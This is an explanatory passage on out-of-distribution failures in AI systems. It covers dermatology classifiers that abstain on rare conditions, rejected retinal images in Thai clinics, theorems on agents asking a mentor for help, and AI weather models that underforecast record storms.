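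The algorithm in the second row of the table draws a ball around each training image, with a radius equal to the size of the gap, and accepts anything inside a ball. It never accepts an outlier, because no outlier can be that close to a training image, and with enough training images the balls cover nearly all normal cases. But the designer has to supply the radius in advance. If it is too large, the balls include outliers, and if it is too small, the system rejects normal images until it has seen vastly more of them. The designer can estimate the radius from outliers already collected, but a novel outlier may lie closer to the normal images than any of the collected ones.

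## Skin conditions missing from training, and handing cases to a doctor

Near outliers are a routine problem in medicine because many rare diseases look like common ones. A skin classifier trained only on common conditions will label a rare rash as the common condition it most resembles, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. It is safer for the classifier to abstain and leave the case to a doctor. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier at Google to do this and estimated the consequences of its wrong answers and abstentions. The networks are old now, but the test was strict because none of its rare conditions had appeared among the labelled training cases.

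### The long tail in dermatology

The team had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs, which medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras, and a diagnosis pooled from several dermatologists. Twenty-six conditions, such as eczema and acne, had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 had fewer, and some had only one. These rare conditions made up 3,130 cases, or 22% of the total, so a classifier limited to the common ones would misdiagnose more than a fifth of the cases even if it made no other mistakes.

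Guha Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods for learning from a few examples per class helped little with rare skin conditions. Such methods also need at least one example, and a clinic will eventually see a condition that has none. The team therefore gave the classifier the easier task of recognising when a case belonged to none of the 26 common conditions. They divided the data as follows.

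| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Cases of common conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The 26 common conditions appear in all three columns, but each rare condition appears in only one. This split is stricter than the one in the 2018 outlier-exposure experiments, which separated the training and test images but not the kinds of things they showed. But the test photographs came from the same clinics and cameras as the training photographs, so the study measures how the classifier handles new diseases but not how it handles new clinics or cameras.

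### A class for each rare condition

Guha Roy and colleagues gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own class, so the network had 94 outputs. A single "reject" class for all the rare conditions, like the "anything else" class that Li and colleagues tested, would have to cover rashes, hair loss and nail disease, which have little in common. The outlier score for a case is the sum of the probabilities of the 68 rare classes.

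They trained the network with a loss that they call hierarchical outlier detection (HOD):

L = −ln p_y − λ ln P_g

Here p_y is the probability of the correct condition, and P_g is the total probability of that condition's group (common or rare). The first term rewards the exact diagnosis, and the second rewards getting the group right, even if the network picks the wrong condition within it.

Suppose the network sees a rare training condition and gives it a probability of 0.2, with 0.3 spread over the other rare conditions and 0.5 over the common ones. The first term pushes down the logit of every wrong condition in proportion to its probability. With λ at 0.1, the second term makes that push a tenth stronger for common conditions and a tenth weaker for the other rare ones. Training therefore moves probability away from the common group faster than it separates the rare conditions from one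 another.

When the network is given a case of a skin disease that was missing from its training, it might assign a probability of 0.3 to eczema, 0.1 to other common conditions combined and 0.15 to each of four rare ones. Eczema is the most likely single diagnosis, but the probabilities of the rare conditions add up to 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 on that total would send the case to a doctor.

### Detection of the held-out conditions

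All rows of the table except the last use the same pretrained network. The figures are percentages, and FPR95 is the false-positive rate at 95% detection.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, no training outliers | 72.1 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| One reject class | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| 68 rare classes, λ = 0 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
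| HOD, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| HOD, λ = 1 | 71.3 | 80.7 | 50.5 |
| Ensemble of five HOD networks | 83.0 | 61.4 | 76.3 |

Outlier exposure, which had worked well on emojis and textures, added less than one point of AUROC here. Splitting the reject class into 68 classes added 2.7 points over a single class. The group term added another 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between training runs, though its effect on FPR95 was clearer. Too much weight on the group term made the diagnoses much less accurate. Even at λ = 0.1, HOD had 2.3 to 5.3 points lower accuracy on common conditions than a single reject class for three of the four kinds of pretraining tested.

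The team also varied the number of rare conditions in training. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 conditions, 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with 68. Guha Roy and colleagues note that it had not levelled off, but the last two steps added only 1.3 and 0.7 points. The number of cases grew along with the number of conditions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training on some rare diseases did help with others, but modestly. An AUROC of 83% still means that, given a random rare case and a random common one, the model scores the common one as more suspicious about one time in six.

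Even that figure may slightly overstate the method's performance, because two of the five networks in the ensemble were also pretrained on about 271,000 more unlabelled skin photographs, some of which may have shown the held-out conditions. The ensemble did better on high-risk conditions, with an AUROC of 89.2%, but the test had only 64 such cases. For the darkest skin types, its AUROC was 94.3%, but 28 common cases and 18 rare ones are too few to conclude much.

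### What a threshold costs

Suppose the ensemble screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a rare condition, and a doctor spends five minutes on each referred case. If the outlier scores of rare and common cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 83% determines what share of common cases is flagged for any given share of rare cases caught. This assumption gives an FPR95 of 61.6%, close to the study's 61.4%. Guha Roy and colleagues do not specify whether their FPR95 counts common cases flagged or rare cases accepted, but the two rates are the same when the curves have equal width.

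| Share of rare cases flagged | Rare cases missed | Common cases referred | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 71 | 14 hours |
| 80% | 40 | 245 | 34 hours |
| 95% | 10 | 493 | 57 hours |
| 100% (everyone referred) | 0 | 800 | 83 hours |

Moving from 50% to 80% takes about 20 minutes of a doctor's time for each extra rare case found, and moving from 80% to 95% takes about 46 minutes. Some referrals of common cases are useful, because the ensemble misdiagnoses about 24% of common conditions and a doctor might correct some of those errors.

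To choose among thresholds, Guha Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, whether the true condition is common or rare, and abstaining on a common condition has a penalty of 0.5. Correct diagnoses and correct abstentions have no penalty. The ensemble had the lowest penalty at a threshold where it caught 92% of rare cases.

That result depends heavily on the share of rare cases in the test set, which was 44%. If the ensemble's errors on common conditions are unrelated to the outlier score, the bell-curve model puts the point with the lowest total penalty at 93% for that share, close to the study's result. The point falls to about 74% when 20% of cases are rare, and to 4% when 1% are rare, where the classifier with the lowest penalty would hardly ever abstain.

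The last figure looks absurd because missing a life-threatening disease carries the same penalty as mislabelling a mild rash. If the penalty for missing a rare case were 50 instead of 1, the threshold with the lowest total penalty at 1% would catch about 88% of them. The team describe the penalties as rough approximations, which a dermatologist checked. To set a sensible threshold, a clinic would need its own penalties and its own estimate of how often rare conditions turn up.

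### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Giving a correct abstention no penalty assumes that a doctor is easy to reach. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, can blind these patients if nobody catches it early. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics where Google was testing a system that screens photographs of the eye for the disease.

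Before the system arrived, nurses emailed a specialist batches of photographs that looked normal. Beede and colleagues report that the answer typically came back within one to two weeks, while MIT Technology Review reports that the whole process took up to 10 weeks. The new system could in principle answer within 10 minutes, with over 90% accuracy.

The system also had an outer layer, a quality check that rejected photographs below a set standard. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blurs or dark areas can hide parts of the eye needed for a definite result. The network was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported that the check rejected more than a fifth of the images.

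Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected picture, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system processed the images remotely. One nurse said staff had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

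The check abstained under covariate shift, as its designers intended. But a dark photograph says more about the lighting in the room than about the patient's eye, so many of the people referred were probably healthy. Patients who can't make the second trip get no diagnosis from either the system or a doctor.

Missed appointments can make a cautious threshold worse than a lax one. In the skin example, suppose that 30% of referred patients give up because of long queues at the 95% threshold. Then 57 of the 190 flagged rare cases never reach a doctor, and with the 10 that the classifier missed, 67 go undiagnosed. If queues are shorter at the 80% threshold and only 10% give up, 56 go undiagnosed.

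Beede writes that Google's researchers amended the study protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the network. The team also considered adapting the model to imperfect images, which would be a form of exception training.

Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with its retinopathy model and licensed it to partners in India and Thailand. We can't tell from that total how many images the system now rejects. Rejection rates can vary a lot with who takes the picture. In a comparison that the medical news outlet MDedge covered, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a trained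 photographer.

### A theorem about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assumed instead that a reliable expert is always available. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they worked out when a learning system, or agent, could then avoid irreparable mistakes while asking for help less and less often.

At each of T steps, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the chance that step t passes without catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product

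μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes μₜ, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent uses the mentor's action for input x′ when the input is really x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

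This assumption is not enough. The 2024 paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets the right action in each independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

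For instance, suppose there are a million steps, L = 1, and the line from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each wrong action then adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. Although no single mistake is very dangerous, the agent's chance of getting through is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

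The positive theorem therefore also assumes that the mentor's way of choosing actions, or policy, belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. One version requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region. Another allows an adversary to choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a good learner. Under either assumption, the following method works:

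1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. For each new input, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that the policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If this input is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.

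The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the added risk of each one to L times the threshold distance. As T grows, the threshold shrinks fast enough that the total added risk approaches zero, but slowly enough that questions become rare.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also do their job well in a world where some actions can't be undone. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that crashes early loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. The average gap per step between the two still approaches zero.

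The approach can be extremely slow. For an input with n dimensions, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 1% after 100 million steps when n = 1, and after 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but think starting from an existing data set could improve the bounds considerably.

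### When the helper or the detector falls short

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. A doctor who avoids catastrophe in 99.9% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better on average. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI. This requirement is hard to meet for rare diseases, because a general doctor may never have seen the condition in a case the classifier refers.

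The theorem also requires the mentor to answer every question before the agent acts. It doesn't account for queues, slow connections, or the limit on how many agents one person can help, which matters for robotaxis. The specialists in Thailand may have been right nearly every time, but there were too few of them.

The theorem also requires the agent to compute distances between inputs perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect OOD detector. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar case for a familiar one, the theorem doesn't limit the damage that follows. The skin ensemble had an AUROC of 83%, far short of perfect detection.

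Newer experiments show how much the detector matters. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026) describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert player, using various detectors to decide when. Several sophisticated OOD detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed chance at every step. The second rule probably worked because an agent that was still playing after a long time had usually missed the coin. That rule would be little use if running to the wrong place were fatal.

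Quitting worked better in a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Plaut reports that prompting the models to quit when they could not rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that only urged caution, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from quitting.

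Liaw and Plaut have also proved a theorem for agents with no mentor, which Plaut summarises in the same agenda. The agent acts only on inputs within a set distance of its training data, and stops acting in any part of that region where it finds its policy does badly. It always abstains on inputs farther out, even though its policy might work on some of them. The set distance is larger for an agent that will run for longer. The proof requires that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution and that rewards change gradually with distance. It also gives abstention a reward of zero, on the assumption that a safe fallback exists. A patient with a dangerous undiagnosed disease may have no safe fallback, since the disease can get worse if untreated.

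## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

A record-breaking hurricane is the same kind of storm as a weak one, unlike a rare skin disease, which is distinct from the common ones it resembles. Because the same physical laws govern weak and strong hurricanes, a weather model might learn those laws from weak storms and apply them to a storm stronger than any in its training data. Researchers can test this directly because they have decades of recorded weather and can choose which storms a model learns from.

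Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its present state, then repeat the step from each new prediction to forecast days ahead. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the motion of the air. Once trained, AI models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models, and the best are more accurate on average weather.

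### A model trained without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet. This AI weather model takes relatively little computing power to train. Tropical cyclones are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. The lower the air pressure at the centre, the stronger the storm. In the ERA5 dataset, which understates the intensity of the strongest storms, a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher on the five-step hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

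The team prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 data.

| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random cut | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
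| No strong Atlantic storms | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

They trained five models on each set, starting from different random weights, so that one lucky or unlucky run could not decide the result. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four A100 processors. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, every model made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

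Hurricane Lee was one of the 20. In 2023 its winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. The models trained on the full data or the random cut forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their pressure forecasts fell below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover. Their pressure forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, while the storm's pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues for a general mathematical audience. Anyone relying on these models would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

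Forecasts of the other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the model strengthened the storm for about a day, then nearly stopped strengthening it close to the intensity limit of its training data. If the forecast began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, the model weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

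Models trained with a random quarter of the examples removed did about as well as models trained on everything, so too little data does not explain the failure of the models trained without strong storms. Those models matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. The usual accuracy scores would therefore have given a weather service no reason to distrust them. The individual forecasts gave no warning either, since those for Lee all predicted that the storm would weaken.

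### Why some storms helped and others did not

The training data did include very low pressure, because the team had left in large cyclones from outside the tropics, which often have central pressures below 988 hPa. These storms didn't help the models with hurricanes, apparently because they work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its winds are strongest near the centre. A mid-latitude cyclone draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds have a different pattern. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but in the mid-latitudes the link is much looser, and very low pressure often comes with light winds.

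Strong storms from another ocean helped much more. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast that the Pacific test storms would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. On three of 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms also did far better on Atlantic storms than models trained without any strong storms. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input implicitly includes location, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The remaining gap may simply be due to having fewer intense storms in the training data.

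Training on one exceptional storm helped with others that had the same mechanism, even across thousands of kilometres of ocean, but not with storms that shared only a pressure reading. This bears on Koopman's heavy-tail argument because a list of exceptions can cover the full range of every variable and still leave out the combination that matters.

One might hope to fix the problem by making the model obey physics. The team checked a balance that holds approximately in real tropical cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

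g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here r is the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind circling it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration of gravity, and f the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude. The left side represents the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side the centrifugal and Coriolis effects that oppose it. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms. Models trained on the full dataset still forecast Category 5 storms well, so violating the balance can't be the main reason the other models failed, and enforcing it might not help with gray swans.

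The experiment covered one model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer models, because these learn in basically the same way, but they say others should test this.

### The dispute over real records

Deleting storms creates an artificial gap in the data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at real records. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into grid cells and found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, ERA5 exceeded these limits in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. (A single heatwave can account for many cases, because it covers many cells.)

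Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). When all weather was counted, the AI models mostly had smaller errors, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The researchers concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local values in their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

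Several papers have since argued that the comparison favoured HRES. The three AI models were trained mainly to minimise squared error or similar losses, so their forecasts lie near the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme of them. HRES produces one physically possible outcome, which may be extreme.

### A perfect average on the hottest days

Suppose the old record for a place is 39°C, and the weather charts look exactly the same on 100 mornings, so nobody can tell in advance how hot each day will get. The temperature reaches 37°C on 70 of those days, 40°C on 20 and 41°C on 10. The best forecast of the average is 38°C every morning. A rival forecaster predicts 40°C every morning.

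| | Forecast of 38°C | Forecast of 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all 100 days | 0 | +2.0 |
| Average error, 30 record days | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Average error, 10 hottest days | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Root-mean-square error, all days | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Root-mean-square error, record days | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Scoring only record days makes the perfect average look too low, and the further a day exceeded the record, the worse the average looks. It also makes the rival look excellent, although 70 of its 100 record warnings were false. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A score that counts only days that turned out extreme favors forecasters who always predict extremes.

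Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general point. If μ is the ideal average forecast of an uncertain outcome Z, and u is a threshold that Z may or may not exceed, then

μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

and raising u can only leave this difference unchanged or make it more negative. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't prove that a model has a cap. They don't rule one out either.

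A fairer test uses probabilities and counts every day. One such score adds up the squared difference between forecast and outcome at all temperatures above the record u:

S = ∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z. The second term is 1 if the actual temperature x was at most z, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who honestly gives 70% to 37°C, 20% to 40°C and 10% to 41°C scores 0.30 on average. Predicting 40°C every day scores 0.80. Predicting 38°C every day scores 0.40, because it gives a record no chance. Even a perfect average is therefore the wrong kind of forecast for warnings.

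To check whether the dilemma explained their result, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. But the result also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, GraphCast's two-day error on heat records was 1.42°C against ERA5, and HRES's was 2.27°C. Against the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts, the errors on the same cases were 1.40°C for GraphCast and 0.87°C for HRES. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records against both references, so the original finding is better supported for wind.

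A later paper that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022. HRES generally scored better than the AI models when only observed records counted, but mostly scored worse at longer forecast lengths when false alarms counted too. The models' error rates imply the following numbers for every 100 records that occurred, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

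| | Heat: caught / false alarms | Cold: caught / false alarms | Wind: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply may prefer HRES despite its many false alarms. The score on which the AI models won can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues found that the models were about equally informative about extremes, except Pangu-Weather, which was less so. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier comparison, first corrected every model's forecasts with the same statistical method, then found GraphCast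 and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings.

### AI forecasts with probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of many possible forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty. ECMWF has long done the same with its physics-based model. Researchers can therefore compare one ensemble with another, rather than an average with a single possible outcome.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model also called FGN. When London broke its July temperature record on July 19, 2022, every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast a lower temperature, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave the record temperature a substantial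 probability. The gap was smaller at 5,778 weather stations whose readings none of the AI models had trained on directly, with 62–63% of records above the whole physics-based ensemble and 50–52% above the AI ones.

Part of this gap is easy to close with a standard statistical correction. ECMWF's ensemble has too little spread near the ground, and once corrected it missed only 9–16% of records on the grid, about as few as WeatherNext 2. The corrected ensemble still did worse on scores that cover every day. Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. HRES therefore has a much smaller error on records than that average, although both come from the same physics-based system. This strongly suggests that part of HRES's earlier lead over the AI models came from the scoring.

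Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, using a score like the one above. In two-day forecasts, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, by 18–34%, and on cold records, by 34–41%. In ten-day forecasts, their leads shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the four led by 16–19% at two days, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

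They then raised the threshold to two local standard deviations beyond the old record. The AI ensembles' lead on heat grew to 55–62%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases went that far, and some were neighbouring cells in the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had also given such heat a probability about eight times its actual frequency, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. When extreme heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. The cold results are more convincing, since WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the tail error on the cold extremes that occurred. For wind at ten days, two of the three leading AI ensembles went from ahead to about 5% behind.

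Results for tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN gave a storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN also located the strongest winds more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak, while those of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within about 10% of the reference on average. FGN's storms still had a realistic link between pressure and wind, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

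### Local records and worldwide ones

The ensemble results are consistent with the storm-removal experiment because the two tests involve forecasts at different distances from the training data. A temperature that breaks London's record is ordinary in Baghdad, so training data from the whole world includes thousands of examples of it. In the storm-removal experiment, the training data had no tropical cyclones below 988 hPa from any region.

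Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied Dubai's April 2024 floods in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. They call an event a regional gray swan if it is stronger than anything in the local training data but the data include equally strong events of the same type elsewhere. A global gray swan is stronger than any event of its type in the data for the whole world. They also distinguish extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker local events, from translocation, in which it learns from strong events in other places.

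Rainfall over a box 100 km wide around Dubai averaged 60 mm in 12 hours. The most in GraphCast's training data for that area was 33 mm, yet the model forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. To find out how, the researchers trained it further on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai itself unchanged. The model still placed the weather system correctly, but its rainfall forecast fell to just over 30 mm. Its earlier success had therefore depended on examples of heavy rain in other places.

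This is a less direct test than removing storms, because the altered data kept the powerful storms elsewhere but falsely showed them bringing moderate rain. It is good evidence that GraphCast applies one rule to many places, but it can't show what the model would have forecast if the strong storms had been missing. Sun and colleagues also found that GraphCast forecast only 30–60 mm of rain for five other storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. They attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

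Smoothing can't explain why the FourCastNet model trained without strong storms failed on Hurricane Lee while the models trained with them reached Category 5. All of these models produce single forecasts that tend towards an average, and they had the same design and training method.

A more serious objection is that the removal experiment left an unusually wide gap, from Category 2 to Category 5, whereas the next unprecedented hurricane may be only slightly stronger than the last. Still, the forecast storms stopped intensifying as soon as they approached 988 hPa, which suggests the edge of the data mattered more than the width of the gap. None of these papers covers an AI ensemble retrained without strong storms, so it is unknown whether one would give a Category 5 storm any meaningful probability. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend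 removal experiments as a separate kind of evidence.

### Manufacturing storms for the training data

If a weather model can't forecast storms stronger than those in its training data, engineers can try to add examples that are stronger, as robotaxi developers add simulated road scenes. Giving more weight to rare storms in training would not be enough, because gray swans don't appear in the data. Generative AI might produce examples, but Sun and colleagues noted in 2025 that no generative model had yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They consider physics-based simulation more promising.

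In *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026), the starting point is an ordinary hurricane. The method uses NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned component, and searches for small changes to the initial weather that would lead to a disaster. It minimises

J = (z − G)² + α × D + β × N

Here z is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface at a chosen point two to four days later, which falls as the pressure falls. G is a very low target value, D is the average squared change to the initial weather, and N is a penalty for unrealistic jumps in the first hour. Because the model is differentiable, a computer can work out how each change to the initial weather would affect J and then improve the changes in 1,000 steps.

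The researchers applied this to Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm turned west towards the US coast, much as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, and merged with a trough of low pressure in the upper air. Its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to it in position or strength. A random search would therefore need a very large number of simulations to find such a storm.

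Hakim and Agrawal suggest that these storms could be used for emergency planning and as synthetic training data. Their model's grid was far too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, where the winds are strongest. In versions with a finer grid, the storm weakened to 929 hPa, still stronger than Sandy. The method also gives no probability for such storms, so modellers can't use it to decide how many to add to the training data. A model trained on too many might forecast disasters that never come, as the physics-based ensemble did with extreme heat. Someone must also specify the type of storm to search for, so the method can produce gray swans but not novel outliers.

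### Forecasters beside the models

Weather services also have an outer layer that few clinics or car companies can match: physics-based models, which don't depend on past examples in the same way as AI models. Zhang and colleagues argue that governments should keep funding these models and run them alongside AI. They found that the AI models tended to get the same record-breaking events wrong, possibly because they shared training data, so a second AI model may add less protection than a physics-based one. Most AI models also take their starting conditions from a physics-based system, so a weather service can't easily switch that system off.

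Human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult both kinds of model and issue the official forecast. In 2025 the center began working with Google DeepMind, the maker of FGN, on AI forecasts of tropical cyclones.

In this arrangement, the forecaster is the monitor and the physics-based models are part of the fallback. The results of Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that a forecaster might trust FGN more for a storm's track and the physics-based ensemble more for its peak winds.

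An AI model's good average record on storm tracks doesn't show how much human forecasters add as a safeguard. That depends on how often they notice when the model is badly wrong (qₖ in the earlier formula), which a seasonal average doesn't measure. The average consists mostly of storms within the range of past experience, and track is the part of the forecast that FourCastNet got right even without strong storms in its training data.

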